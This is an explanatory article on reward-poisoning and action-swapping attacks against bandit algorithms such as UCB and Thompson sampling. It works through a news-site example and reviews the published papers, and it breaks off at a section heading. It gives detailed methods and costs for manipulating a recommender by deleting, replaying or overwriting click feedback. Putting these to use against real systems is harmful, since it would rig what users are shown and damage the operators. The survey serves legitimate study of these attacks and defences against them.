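# Reward poisoning attacks on bandit learners and the information an attacker needs

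## How bandit learners use rewards, and what an attacker may know

In each round of a multi-armed bandit problem, a learner, here always an algorithm, picks one of several options and receives a reward for that option only. It can find out which option is best only by trying them, and every trial of a poor option uses up a round. The name comes from the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit". A gambler facing a row of machines with different, unknown payouts has to decide which lever to pull next. The original application was medical trials. *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (Slivkins, 2019) lists modern ones, including the choice of headlines, advertisements, search results and film recommendations.

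In a reward poisoning attack, someone with access to the rewards changes them before they reach the bandit learner. The learner then learns from false values and can settle on the option the attacker prefers. Some published attacks require the attacker to know the exact average reward of every option, some require only the ranking of the options, and some require neither.

### The bandit problem

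Suppose a news site has three articles for one slot on its front page. Article 1 gets clicks from 90% of the visitors who see it, article 2 from 60%, and article 3 from 30%. (Real click rates are far lower.) The site does not know these rates. It shows each visitor one article and records 1 for a click and 0 for no click. An attacker wants the site to show article 2.

Each article is an arm, and the number of arms, K, is three here. The number of rounds, T, is called the horizon. An arm's expected reward, μ, is the average reward it would give over many untampered pulls, so μ₁ = 0.9, μ₂ = 0.6 and μ₃ = 0.3. In a stochastic bandit, the basic version of the problem, each arm's rewards are drawn independently from a distribution that doesn't change between rounds. The gap between two arms is the difference between their expected rewards. Article 1 and the attacker's target, article 2, have a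 gap of 0.3.

Regret measures a learner's performance by the reward it loses by not choosing the best arm every time. In *Further Optimal Regret Bounds for Thompson Sampling*, Agrawal and Goyal (2012) calculate it by multiplying each arm's gap to the best arm by its expected number of pulls, then adding the results. If the site shows article 2 a hundred times and article 3 fifty times, its regret is 100 × 0.3 + 50 × 0.6 = 60 clicks. When a learner has sublinear regret, its average loss per round tends to zero as T grows.

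### Three selection rules

The simplest standard algorithm is ε-greedy. With a small probability ε it picks an arm at random, and otherwise it picks the arm with the highest average reward so far. Usually ε shrinks over time. *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) uses ε = cK/t in round t, where K is the number of arms and c is a constant.

UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each arm's average reward. In Slivkins's version, the bonus after n pulls is √(2 log T / n), where T is the total number of rounds and log is the natural logarithm. The learner picks the arm with the highest sum of average and bonus. With a million rounds, an article with an average of 0.6 scores about 1.13 after 100 showings and about 0.65 after 10,000. The learner can therefore pick an arm because it has done well or because it has hardly been tried.

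Thompson sampling keeps a probability distribution over each arm's expected reward. When the reward is a click or no click, each distribution starts out uniform between 0 and 1. After S clicks and F non-clicks on an arm, its distribution is a beta distribution with parameters S + 1 and F + 1, which narrows as the counts grow. Each round, the algorithm draws one number from each arm's distribution and picks the arm with the highest draw. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (Russo, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) gives an example with two arms that have been tried many times, with averages of 0.6 and 0.4, and a third with an estimate of 0.4 from only a handful of trials. Thompson sampling picks them with probabilities of about 0.82, 0 and 0.18. The random trials of ε-greedy would pick the second arm as often as the third, even though the second is almost certainly worse than the first and the third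 is still uncertain.

All of these rules estimate how good each arm is only from the rewards of past rounds, so whoever controls those rewards has a good deal of control over which arms the learner chooses.

### Why worse arms get so few pulls

Over T rounds, a good learner pulls a worse arm only about (log T)/gap² times, where the gap is the difference in mean reward between that arm and the best one. In most attacks, how much the attacker must change the rewards depends on this count, and the derivation for UCB is short.

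Slivkins shows that, with probability at least 1 − 2/T², every arm's average lies within its bonus of the true expected reward in all rounds at once. When this holds, the site shows article 3 only if its score is at least as high as article 1's, which is at least 0.9. But article 3's score is at most 0.3 plus two bonuses, because the average may exceed the true rate by one bonus and the rule adds another. So 0.3 + 2√(2 log T / n) ≥ 0.9, and solving for n gives at most 8 (log T)/0.6² showings. Over a million rounds, that limit is about 307 showings for article 3 and about 1,228 for article 2, whose gap is half as large. This leaves more than 998,000 rounds for article 1.

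The gap is squared because the error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so detecting half the gap takes four times the data. The logarithm accounts for the extra samples needed to be almost certainly right over T rounds.

For Thompson sampling, Agrawal and Goyal prove a tighter bound. The expected number of pulls of a worse arm is at most slightly more than (log T)/d, plus a constant that does not grow with T, where d is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This divergence measures how easily data tell two click rates apart, and it is never smaller than twice the squared gap. For a million rounds, the leading term is about 13 showings of article 3 and 44 of article 2. Agrawal and Goyal cite a result of Lai and Robbins that leaves little room to improve the bound. The regret of any bandit algorithm must grow at least logarithmically, at the rate this bound attains,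 so a learner has to keep returning to the worse arms, though less and less often.

How often ε-greedy pulls worse arms depends on how quickly ε falls. Once the observed averages rank the arms correctly, the learner pulls worse arms only in random trials. With ε = cK/t, each arm gets about c log T of these trials, whatever its gap. Slivkins analyses a slower schedule in which ε falls roughly as t^(−1/3). Random trials then take up on the order of T^(2/3) rounds, or 10,000 in a million, which is far more than log T but a share of all rounds that shrinks towards zero as T grows.

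### How an attacker alters rewards

Jun and colleagues set out the attack round by round:

1. The learner chooses an arm.
2. The world produces the true reward.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the true reward, and decides how much to add or subtract, if anything.
4. The learner receives the altered reward and updates its averages or distributions, unaware that anyone has touched it.

This is plausible in large systems. Jun and colleagues point out that one component chooses the arm, another collects the reward and a third updates the learner, so an attacker can interfere with the data passing between them. *Data Poisoning Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Shroff, 2019) also describes an offline version, in which a site shows articles all day and updates its learner at night, and the attacker edits the day's log before the update. The attacker then aims only to make the learner pick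 the target with high probability in the next round.

For attacks during use, success usually means that the learner chooses the target arm in T − o(T) rounds and the attacker's total cost is o(T), where o(T) stands for any quantity that grows more slowly than T. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) applies the same standard to learners built for rewards that follow no fixed distribution. *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification* (Rangi, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses a weaker standard, under which an attack succeeds if regret, measured in true rewards, grows in proportion to T. An attack that makes the site show article 2 almost always meets this standard too, since the site loses 0.3 clicks per visitor, or about 300,000 in a million rounds. But an attack can meet the weaker standard without meeting the usual one. If the site shows article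 2 to one visitor in ten, regret still grows in proportion to T, at 30,000 clicks per million rounds, yet article 1 may get nearly all the other visitors.

There are three common ways to measure the extent of an attack. The first is the total size of all changes to the rewards, used by Jun and colleagues and in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2024), where this total is the attacker's budget. The second is the number of rounds in which the attacker changes a reward; Rangi and colleagues track both. When rewards lie between 0 and 1, no change can exceed 1, so the total size is never larger than the number of altered rounds. For clicks the two are equal, because every change adds or removes a whole click. The third is the number of fake records, which applies when an attacker cannot change real feedback but can invent visitors, as in *Practical Adversarial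 Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (2025). There, the invented rewards must also stay within the system's range, such as one to five stars.

Liu and Shroff use a variant of the first measure for offline attacks, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It gives one large change more weight than many small ones with the same total. For example, ten changes of 0.1 and one change of 1 both add up to 1, but this measure is about 0.32 for the ten small changes and 1 for the single large one.

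### Pushing the target up or pulling the others down

To get article 2 shown, the attacker could make it look better than article 1. This requires raising article 2's average reward by a little over 0.3, which means recording a false click for more than three quarters of the visitors who see it and do not click. Once this works, the site shows article 2 to nearly everyone, and the attacker has to keep adding false clicks at the same rate. If the false clicks stop, article 2's average drifts back towards 0.6 and the site returns to article 1. The attack therefore needs at least about 300,000 false clicks over a million rounds, and twice that over two million.

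Lowering article 1's apparent click rate requires changing far fewer clicks. Suppose the attacker deletes five of every nine clicks on it, at random, so that its rate appears to be 0.4. The learner then has an ordinary bandit problem with rates of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3, in which article 2 is the best arm. Because article 1 now appears 0.2 worse than article 2, the UCB bound implies that the learner will show it at most about 2,763 times in a million rounds. At an average of 0.5 deleted clicks per showing, the attacker deletes about 1,400 clicks in total. Doubling the number of rounds adds about 5% to that total.

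Jun and colleagues make this argument and check it in a simulation with two arms, whose expected rewards are 1 and 0, over 10,000 rounds. When the attacker raised the target arm's rewards, the total change to the rewards grew linearly with time. When the attacker lowered the other arm's rewards instead, it grew logarithmically, because the faster the learner abandons an arm that looks poor, the fewer rewards the attacker has to alter. An attacker who knows the exact click rates can compute how far to lower the rewards, and Jun and colleagues call the resulting scheme the oracle attack.

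### What the attacker may know

Eight kinds of knowledge matter in the published attacks.

| Knowledge | In the example | Use to the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Exact expected rewards | 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 | Computing the smallest reduction that makes the target look best |
| Bounds on the gaps | Article 1 leads article 2 by at most 0.4 | Choosing a reduction that is certainly large enough, if perhaps wasteful |
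| Ordering | 1 above 2 above 3 | Telling which arms beat the target, though not by how much |
| Reward range | Every reward is 0 or 1 | Finding the lowest reward the system accepts |
| Noise level | How widely single rewards scatter around their mean | Judging how far to trust an average of observed rewards |
| The learner's algorithm | UCB, say | Predicting how the next choice will respond to a change |
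| Horizon T | A million visitors | Weighing a large early outlay against later savings |
| Chosen arm | This visitor saw article 1 | Altering a reward only when it belongs to an arm other than the target |

An attacker may know some of these things without knowing the others. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' work does not know the expected rewards, but does know the noise level and the algorithm, and sees each chosen arm with its true reward. Liu and Shroff drop the assumption that the attacker knows the algorithm. *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks* assumes an attacker with full knowledge of both learner and environment, which makes sense for a defence that has to hold in the worst case. Some of this knowledge also implies the rest of it in part. An attacker who knows the exact expected rewards also knows the order of the arms, and knowing that rewards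 lie between 0 and 1, as they do for clicks, gives a usable bound on the noise level.

The last row of the table separates strong attackers, who see the chosen arm before altering the reward, from weak attackers, who must decide on the alterations before the learner chooses. A weak attacker who wants to corrupt the clicks on article 1 must prepare to do so for every visitor, even though the site may show article 1 to very few of them. Jun and colleagues describe a weak model that measures the attack in each round by the largest change prepared for any arm, whether or not the learner picks that arm. Liu and Shroff use this difference in what the attacker sees to explain why one line of work produced a learner that withstands weak attackers, while another showed that strong attackers can hijack the existing algorithms.

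The ordering has two uses that are easily confused. The first is to tell whether the attack does any harm. An attacker who wants to damage the site but targets article 1 by mistake alters rewards to make the site do what it would have done anyway. To avoid this, he only needs to know one arm that is not the best. An attacker who simply wants readers for article 2, perhaps because he wrote it, does not need even that.

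The attacker can also use this information to decide which arms' rewards to lower. Only article 1 has a higher click rate than the target, since article 3 is already below it. An attacker who can't tell them apart has to lower both, but this adds few deletions. If he deletes every click on article 3 as well, the UCB bound limits it to about 307 showings in a million rounds, so he deletes roughly 92 clicks unnecessarily. Not knowing how far to lower article 1 is more serious, because too small a cut leaves it in the lead and the attack fails. The ordering doesn't help him choose the size of the cut, since it would be the same if article 1 had a click rate of 0.61.

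## The attack that needs exact expected rewards

The attacker in the oracle attack of Jun and colleagues knows the expected reward of every arm. He never touches the target arm's rewards. Whenever the learner pulls some other arm i, he subtracts

max(μᵢ − μ_target + ξ, 0)

from the reward, where ξ is a small positive margin. (Jun and colleagues write ε for the margin, but that letter is also the exploration rate in ε-greedy, so ξ, the symbol in Liu and Shroff, is less confusing.) The subtraction closes the gap between arm i and the target and then puts arm i a further ξ behind. If arm i is already at least ξ below the target, the formula gives 0 and the attacker leaves it alone.

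On the news site, with article 2 as the target and ξ = 0.1, the attacker subtracts 0.4 from every reward of article 1 and nothing from article 3. He can't literally do this, because a click record holds only 0 or 1. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* criticises the model of Jun and colleagues partly because it lets the attacker change a reward by any amount. But he can get the same average effect by deleting four of every nine clicks on article 1.

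### Why the learner settles on the target

After the subtraction, arm i's rewards are still independent draws from a fixed distribution, but with a lower mean. The learner therefore faces an ordinary stochastic bandit problem in which the target is the best arm. Its regret guarantee holds for every such problem, so the learner is guaranteed to choose the target nearly all the time.

To derive the cost, suppose the learner's regret in the altered problem is at most C log T, for some constant C. Every arm except the target is at least ξ worse than the target, so each pull of such an arm adds at least ξ to this regret. The learner therefore pulls each non-target arm i at most (C log T)/ξ times in expectation. Since there are K − 1 such arms, the target gets T − O(log T) pulls in expectation.

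The attacker changes the reward only when the learner pulls one of the other arms, and each time he subtracts the fixed amount for that arm. The expected total he subtracts is therefore of order log T times the sum of these fixed amounts over the other arms. This is Proposition 1 of Jun and colleagues, which Liu and Shroff restate as their Proposition 3. The argument holds for any learner with logarithmic regret. The attack also works on a learner with a weaker sublinear regret guarantee, but that learner pulls the other arms more often, so the attacker subtracts more in total.

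### How large to make the margin

Against UCB, a smaller margin ξ increases the total amount by which the attacker must change rewards. Each change is smaller, but the number of pulls that need one grows with 1/ξ². The table applies the running example's UCB bound to article 1 over a million rounds.

| Margin ξ | Average cut per showing | Article 1's apparent click rate | Most showings of article 1 | Expected clicks deleted at that limit |
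|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 276,310 | 88,419 |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 11,052 | 4,421 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2,763 | 1,382 |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0 | 307 | 276 |

In the last row, the attacker has deleted every click, so he can't lower the rewards any further. If rewards have no lower limit, he can keep increasing the margin, but the learner will still try each arm a few times. Beyond some point, a bigger margin only increases the change he has to make on those few pulls. Jun and colleagues show that the best margin grows like √(log T), which makes the total change to the rewards grow like K√(log T) instead of log T. The attacker has to know the horizon T in advance to set this margin.

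The opposite holds against ε-greedy, because the number of random trials does not depend on how bad an article looks. With an exploration rate of cK/t and c = 10, article 1 is shown at random about 138 times in a million rounds. A cut of 0.4 per showing removes about 55 clicks, and a cut of 0.9 removes about 124. The attacker should therefore choose the smallest margin that reliably keeps article 1's average below article 2's.

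### Subtracting the same amount from every arm

Jun and colleagues also consider an attacker who doesn't know the expected rewards and subtracts a constant A from the reward of every arm except the target, which they call the heuristic constant attack. By their Proposition 2, the attack succeeds if and only if A is larger than the largest gap in expected reward between a better arm and the target. When it succeeds, the expected total it subtracts over T rounds is of order A log T.

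Suppose the attacker on the news site guesses A = 0.2. Article 1's rate falls from 0.9 to 0.7, which is still above article 2's 0.6, so the learner keeps showing article 1 and the attack fails. The UCB bound limits article 2 to about 11,000 of the million rounds. The attacker still deletes an average of 0.2 clicks each time article 1 is shown, or almost 198,000 clicks in all.

With A = 0.4, article 1's expected reward falls to 0.5 and the attack succeeds. The attacker deletes at most about 4,400 clicks on article 1, plus roughly 90 on article 3, which the oracle attack would have left alone. The failed attack deletes more than forty times as many clicks as the successful one, because the learner keeps recommending article 1 and so keeps producing clicks for the attacker to delete.

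Jun and colleagues checked the threshold in a two-arm simulation with a gap of 1, trying A = 1.2 and A = 0.8 against both ε-greedy and UCB. With A = 1.2, the learner chose the target arm in nearly every round. With A = 0.8, the attack was too small to make the target arm the better one.

A cut that exactly equals the gap isn't enough either. Liu and Shroff treat this case in their proof. If A = 0.3, articles 1 and 2 both appear to have a rate of 0.6. Showing article 1 then adds no regret in the altered problem, so the regret guarantee no longer limits how often the learner shows it. The attacker may have to keep cutting rewards indefinitely.

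An attacker who sees which article the site shows will notice that a cut is too small, and he can increase it. But the learner's averages still include the earlier rewards. Suppose the site has shown article 1 ten thousand times at an apparent rate of 0.7 before the attacker raises the cut from 0.2 to 0.4. New showings then have an apparent rate of 0.5, and it takes another ten thousand of them to bring the average down to 0.6.

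### A bound on the gap is enough

Liu and Shroff let the constant differ from arm to arm. Their attacker guesses an upper bound Cₐ on how far each arm a's mean reward exceeds the target's, and subtracts Cₐ from the reward whenever the learner pulls that arm. According to their Proposition 4, the attack succeeds if and only if every Cₐ is larger than max(μₐ − μ_target, 0), and the total amount subtracted is then of order log T times the sum of the constants.

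The "only if" is slightly too strong. For article 3 the maximum is 0, so the proposition requires the attacker to subtract a positive amount, however small. But article 3 is already 0.3 below the target, and the attack works just as well if the attacker leaves its rewards unchanged. The condition is necessary only for arms that are at least as good as the target.

The attacker needs only a number that is certainly larger than each relevant gap, and he can find one from rough bounds on the expected rewards, without knowing their exact values. If he knows that article 1's rate is at most 0.95 and article 2's is at least 0.55, the gap cannot exceed 0.4, so any cut above 0.4 works.

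The attacker cannot work out such a number from the ordering alone. If rewards have no upper limit, then for any cut A, some bandit problem with the same ordering has a best arm that leads the target by more than A, and the attack fails on that problem by Proposition 2.

The reward range bounds the gap, which cannot exceed 1 when all rewards lie between 0 and 1. But subtracting 1 or more would push most rewards below the lowest value the system accepts. An attacker who stops at that value is replacing the reward with the minimum instead of subtracting a fixed amount, which is a different attack with its own drawbacks.

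Even the oracle attack tolerates some error in the expected rewards, because the margin ξ can make up for it. Suppose the attacker believes that the rates of articles 1 and 2 are 0.85 and 0.62, when they are actually 0.9 and 0.6. With ξ = 0.1, he cuts article 1's rate by 0.33, to 0.57, and the attack still succeeds. But only 0.03 of the margin is left, and the UCB bound now allows almost 123,000 showings of article 1. At that limit he deletes about 40,500 clicks, roughly nine times as many as with the right values. An attacker who is unsure of the rates is therefore better off cutting too much than too little.

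Han and Scarlett (2021) found much the same for Gaussian process bandits in *Adversarial Attacks on Gaussian Process Bandits*. In these problems, the learner picks points in a continuous space and assumes that nearby points give similar rewards. The attacker wants it to pick points in a target region. The clipping attack requires the attacker to know the whole reward function, because it lowers only those rewards outside the region that would compete with the best one inside. The aggressive subtraction attack subtracts the same amount from the reward at every point outside the region, so the attacker only needs to choose a large enough amount.

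In experiments on functions of up to six dimensions, clipping usually gave the better balance between succeeding and keeping changes to the rewards small, though aggressive subtraction also worked well. Subtraction did better on one bowl-shaped function with a single peak, even though clipping uses exact knowledge of the rewards. Han and Scarlett think that clipping left a wide flat area that the learner spent a long time exploring, whereas subtracting uniformly kept the slope of the bowl, so the learner could quickly rule out the low parts. They also observe that setting the subtraction too high is often safer than setting it too low.

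### What perfect knowledge cannot save

*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives lower bounds showing that, against ε-greedy, even an attacker with exact knowledge can't succeed with much less total change to the rewards than the oracle attack makes. Suppose there are two arms, the worse of which is the target, and the exploration rate is again cK/t. The attacker can't prevent the random pulls of the better arm, whose number is of order log T. For the learner to keep choosing the target in its other rounds, the better arm's average must be below the target's. The attacker must therefore remove at least about the gap from each of those random pulls, for a total of order gap × log T, which the oracle attack already achieves.

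For UCB, the lower bound is of order gap + σ√(log T), where σ is the noise level. The oracle attack with a fixed margin exceeds this bound because its total change to the rewards grows like log T, but the version whose margin grows with the horizon has the same √(log T) growth as the bound. Zuo's proofs rely only on the rewards the learner must have received to behave as the attacker wants. They assume nothing about what the attacker knows, so they also apply to an attacker who knows every expected reward exactly.

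### Who might know the expected rewards

Jun and colleagues call the oracle attack impractical because an attacker almost never knows the expected rewards, and they use it as a benchmark for attacks that work without this knowledge. They are right that an attacker almost never has the exact values. Even the site's own staff don't, since a site that knew its click rates exactly would not need a bandit learner. But the attack needs only a bound on the gaps between expected rewards, so it is more useful to ask who could estimate those rewards reasonably well.

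An insider could have such information, and there is a documented market for it. The US Department of Justice announced the indictment of six people over a scheme to bribe Amazon employees and contractors. Prosecutors alleged that consultants to Amazon marketplace sellers obtained information about the company's internal algorithms and used it to flood competitors' listings with fake negative reviews. The consultants also paid for intelligence on competitors' revenue, customers and advertising campaigns, according to a September 2020 report on the indictment in The Columbian. Two defendants later admitted in plea agreements that they had conspired to pay bribes for confidential business information, according to the Department of Justice.

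The alleged scheme combined inside information about rivals with false feedback that made them look worse, but it was not an oracle attack. The reviews were invented records rather than altered rewards, and a competitor's revenue does not give its average reward per showing unless the attacker also knows how often customers saw the product.

A former operator is a weaker candidate because his figures go out of date. They may be useless within days on a news site, where the articles change, but could stay useful for months in a shop with a stable range. He may also be able to update them. One suspect in the Amazon case first took bribes as an employee and later paid his former colleagues as an outside consultant, according to Computing's *Six indicted for bribing staff to manipulate Amazon Marketplace*.

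An attacker with access to the logs can calculate each arm's average reward directly. *Beyond Reward Suppression* (2026) assumes such an attacker, who sees the untampered log before the learner is deployed and also knows the learner's algorithm, the horizon and the range of valid rewards. But the log may hold little data about the target arm, since a good learner seldom pulls the worse arms.

If UCB has shown article 2 a thousand times, the article's observed click rate is very likely within 0.05 of its true rate. Article 1 has been shown far more often, so the attacker can conclude with some confidence that the gap is below about 0.35. Thompson sampling may have shown article 2 only about 44 times in a million rounds. The error could then be about 0.22 at the same level of confidence, so to be safe the attacker has to assume a gap of up to 0.52. The attacker can still make a large enough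 cut in this example, because lowering article 1's click rate by 0.55 would leave it positive.

The attack also provides this access, since an attacker who sees every chosen arm and its true reward can keep a running average for each arm. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* describes the ability to alter the reward in every round as unrealistic for systems such as recommenders. This ability is harder to get than rough knowledge of the gaps, because an attacker who has it can estimate the expected rewards during the attack.

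## Attacks that need only the ordering, or less

In the oracle attack, the attacker has to decide how much to subtract from the reward, and the attack fails if he subtracts too little. He can avoid this decision by replacing the reward with one he knows is low enough, either a reward from an arm that is worse than the target or the reward floor, the lowest reward the system accepts. Neither method requires him to know any arm's expected reward.

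The examples again use three articles with click rates of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and article 2 as the target, but now with 100,000 visitors. With T = 100,000, 8 log T is about 92.1, so UCB shows a worse-looking article at most about 92.1/gap² times. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002) proved the textbook version of this bound in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*. Their version applies to the expected number of showings and adds a constant of about 4.3.

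### Playing a worse arm in place of the chosen one

*Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits* (Liu and Lai, 2020) studies an attacker who cannot edit rewards but can change which arm is played. (This is Guanlin Liu, not the Fang Liu of Liu and Shroff.) On the news site, the learner picks article 1, the attacker has the site show article 3, and the visitor clicks or doesn't click on article 3. The learner doesn't know about the swap, so it records the result under article 1. Liu and Lai measure the size of the attack by the number of swaps.

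If the attacker swaps every time the learner picks article 1, the three articles appear to have click rates of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.3, so article 2 looks best by 0.3. UCB picks article 1 at most about 1,023 times in 100,000 rounds, and each of those rounds requires one swap. The attacker does nothing when the learner picks article 3. Article 2 gets the remaining rounds, about 98,000.

If the attacker showed visitors article 2 whenever the learner picked article 1, article 1 would appear to have a rate of 0.6, the same as the target. The learner would have no reason to drop article 1, so the attacker would have to keep swapping for as long as the site ran. By instead showing a poor article to about a thousand visitors, he gets the learner to choose article 2 on its own.

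The argument works with any arm w whose expected reward is below the target's, provided the attacker also swaps in w for any arm that might be better than w. Every arm except the target then gives an average reward of at most μ_w, so the target leads by at least μ_target − μ_w, and a learner with sublinear regret chooses it in all but a vanishing share of rounds. Using the worst arm maximizes the lead and so keeps the number of swaps low. If the only available substitute had a click rate of 0.5, the lead would be 0.1 and the limit on showings of article 1 would rise to about 9,210.

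In the version with the worst arm, the attacker uses the expected rewards only to find out which arm is worst. The ordering of the arms would be enough for that, and the attack needs even less, since he only has to know one arm that is worse than the target. Liu and Lai nevertheless present this version as an oracle attack, open to someone who knows the expected rewards, and call it impractical for anyone else.

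The attacker does have to be right about that arm. Suppose he wrongly thinks article 1 is poor and shows it whenever the learner picks article 3. Articles 1 and 3 then both appear to have a rate of 0.9, and UCB shows article 2 at most about 1,023 times. The learner keeps picking both 1 and 3, and the attacker makes a swap each time it picks article 3. He may make tens of thousands of swaps that work against him.

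### When the target is last

If the attacker wants to promote article 3, swapping doesn't work. Every article he could show in place of article 1 has a click rate of at least 0.3, so in the long run article 1's apparent rate can't fall below 0.3. The most he can do is show article 3 every time, which makes all three articles look equally good.

He could also raise article 3's apparent rate by showing article 1 when the learner picks article 3. But to keep that rate a fixed amount above 0.3 while the learner picks article 3 in nearly all the rounds, he needs a number of swaps proportional to T. An attacker who can edit rewards avoids this because he can push article 1's apparent rate below 0.3.

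Liu and Lai prove a formal version for UCB. If the number of swaps grows only logarithmically, no attack can make the learner choose the worst arm in more than T − O(T^α) rounds with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is below one half and α is below 9/(64K). This is weaker than the argument above suggests. With ten arms, α is below about 0.014, so T^α is below about 1.25 even over ten million rounds. An attack that left the other arms √T rounds would satisfy the usual definition of success without contradicting the theorem. The theorem does rule out doing as well as the attack on a better target, which leaves the other arms only about log T rounds.

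### Finding a worse arm when the ordering is unknown

An attacker who doesn't know which arm is worst can find out while he attacks. He sees which arm the site actually played, so he can keep correct averages for all the arms, while the learner's averages mix rewards from different arms. Liu and Lai's attack relies on this difference in information.

The attacker leaves the first K rounds alone, in which UCB tries each arm once. After that, whenever the learner picks a non-target arm, he plays the arm with the lowest lower confidence bound (LCB). He calculates the bound from his own records as the arm's average minus

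√((2σ²/N) log(π²KN²/(3δ))),

where N is the number of times the site has really played the arm, σ is the noise level and δ is a small probability of error that he accepts. This is UCB turned upside down. UCB gives little-tried arms the benefit of the doubt because they might be the best, and this rule tries them because they might be the worst.

The attacker soon stops playing the wrong arms. He plays article 1 as a substitute only if its lower bound, which is its average reward minus a margin, is below that of article 3. With high probability, article 3's lower bound is at most 0.3, and article 1's is at least 0.9 minus twice article 1's margin. He can therefore choose article 1 only while its margin exceeds 0.3. With σ = 1/2, which is large enough for any reward between 0 and 1, and δ = 0.05, he can no longer choose it after about 157 plays. For article 2 the limit is about 629 plays, but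 the learner's own choices of article 2 count towards it, so the attacker soon rules it out as well.

Liu and Lai prove that if the target isn't the worst arm, then with probability at least 1 − 2δ the attacker makes at most order log T swaps, and the target is played in all the remaining rounds. This bound is roughly proportional to σ²/Δ², where Δ is the target's lead over the worst arm. For the three articles, their full formula gives at most about 6,120 non-target rounds in 100,000, with probability at least 0.9. If the attacker already knows that article 3 is the worst, the textbook bound gives at most about 2,047. The two figures come from different proofs and slightly different versions of UCB, so the factor of three is only a rough guide to how much the search for the worst arm adds.

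The bound also grows when another arm is almost as bad as the worst one, because the attacker needs more data to tell them apart. This probably overstates the difficulty, since if two articles have click rates of 0.30 and 0.31, it hardly matters to the attacker which one he shows.

The experiments use ten arms with normally distributed rewards over ten million rounds. In the main experiment, the target's expected reward is 0.2, the worst arm's is 0.1 and the other eight range from 0.3 to 1.0. Averaged over 20 trials, the attack made UCB choose the target in nearly every round. Liu and Lai then raised the standard deviation of the rewards from 0.1 to 0.3 and 0.5. The number of swaps increased, as their formula predicts, but stayed at or below roughly 30,000 in the plots, or 0.3% of the rounds.

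Another experiment compared the search attack with the oracle version, using a limit of 2,000 swaps and a target arm with an expected reward of 0.6. UCB's regret grew linearly under both attacks. The attacker who had to look for the worst arm therefore still did serious damage with the same small budget, although the experiment covered only one set of arms.

### Replaying rewards recorded from a worse arm

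An attacker who can edit rewards can produce the same effect without changing what visitors see. He keeps a list of rewards recorded from article 3. Each time the learner picks article 1, he replaces the real reward with an unused one from the list.

The learner can't distinguish this from a swap. In both cases it picks article 1 and receives an independent draw from article 3's reward distribution, so all its later choices have the same probabilities. The proof that swapping works therefore also proves that replaying works. *Action-Manipulation Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the conference version of Liu and Lai's paper, describes swapping as a restricted kind of reward manipulation, in which the attacker can only replace a reward with a random draw from another arm.

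With swapping, visitors see article 3 and the site really loses clicks. With replaying, they see article 1 and most of them click on it, but the learner never receives most of those clicks.

The attacker changes a record only when the replayed reward differs from the real one. Nine in ten visitors click on article 1, and seven in ten of the replayed records show no click, so he deletes a click in 63% of these rounds. He adds a click in another 3%. Over at most 1,023 showings, he makes about 675 changes. If he knew both click rates, he could reach the same apparent rate of 0.3 by deleting two of every three clicks, which would take about 614 changes, so he makes only about 10% more changes without knowing them.

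The attacker may run out of records, since a good learner rarely shows a poor article. But he can reuse the same records as long as their average is clearly below the target's click rate. With 50 records from article 3, the standard error of the average is about 0.065, so the average is very unlikely to reach 0.6. The replayed rewards are also all values the system has accepted before, unlike rewards altered by exact subtraction.

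### Overwriting with the reward floor

Rangi and colleagues describe an even simpler attack for rewards between 0 and 1. The attacker reports a reward of 0 whenever the learner picks an arm other than the target, and otherwise leaves the reward unchanged.

The attacker has to know which arm is the target, whether the learner has just picked it, and what the lowest reward is. He doesn't need to know the expected rewards or their ordering, or to see the true reward before he overwrites it. On the news site, he could carry out the attack by blocking every click report that doesn't come from article 2.

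Proposition 1 of Rangi and colleagues covers any learner whose regret without an attack is of order (log T)^α/gap^β, summed over the worse arms, where α and β are at least 1. The proof has three steps:

1. After the overwriting, the target has its true expected reward, μ_target, and every other arm has an expected reward of 0. The target is now the best arm, and its gap to each of the others is μ_target.
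2. The learner's regret in this altered problem is therefore of order (K − 1)(log T)^α/μ_target^β.
3. Each pull of a non-target arm adds exactly μ_target to this regret. Dividing by μ_target gives the expected number of such pulls, which is of order (K − 1)(log T)^α/μ_target^(β+1).

The attacker changes rewards only in those rounds, so the same bound applies to the number of altered rounds and to the total size of the changes. For UCB, α and β are both 1, and the bound is of order (K − 1)(log T)/μ_target². The proposition guarantees only that the target gets a number of pulls proportional to T, but the proof shows that all but about (log T)^α of the rounds go to the target, which meets the usual definition of success.

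The competitors' click rates affect only how many clicks there are to delete. The number of showings depends on how far the target's expected reward is above the floor, which isn't always 0. Ratings, for example, may start at one star. If the target earns no more than the floor, the attack fails.

The next table gives the maximum number of times a learner would show each competitor in 100,000 rounds while the attacker overwrites its rewards. For Thompson sampling, the figure is the leading term of Agrawal and Goyal's bound.

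| Target's click rate | UCB | Thompson sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 256 | 13 |
| 0.3 | 1,023 | 32 |
| 0.1 | 9,210 | 109 |
| 0.03 | No useful limit | 378 |

In the last row, the UCB bound is about 102,000, more than the number of rounds. This matters because real click rates are often closer to 3% than to 60%. UCB's bonus is the same for rare clicks as for common ones, so it takes a very long time to distinguish an article with no clicks from one with a click rate of 0.03.

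Thompson sampling learns much faster from the false data, so it is much easier to attack when the target has a low click rate. After n showings of an article without a click, the probability that its draw exceeds the target's click rate is (1 − μ_target)^(n+1). For a target with a click rate of 0.03, that probability falls to about one in 100,000 after 378 showings.

Proposition 1 assumes that the attack begins in the first round. If the learner has already shown article 1 ten thousand times and has accurately estimated its click rate at 0.9, the attacker must set the reward to zero the next 5,000 or so times the article is shown to bring the average down to 0.6. This deletes about 4,500 clicks.

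### Why the total has to grow like log T

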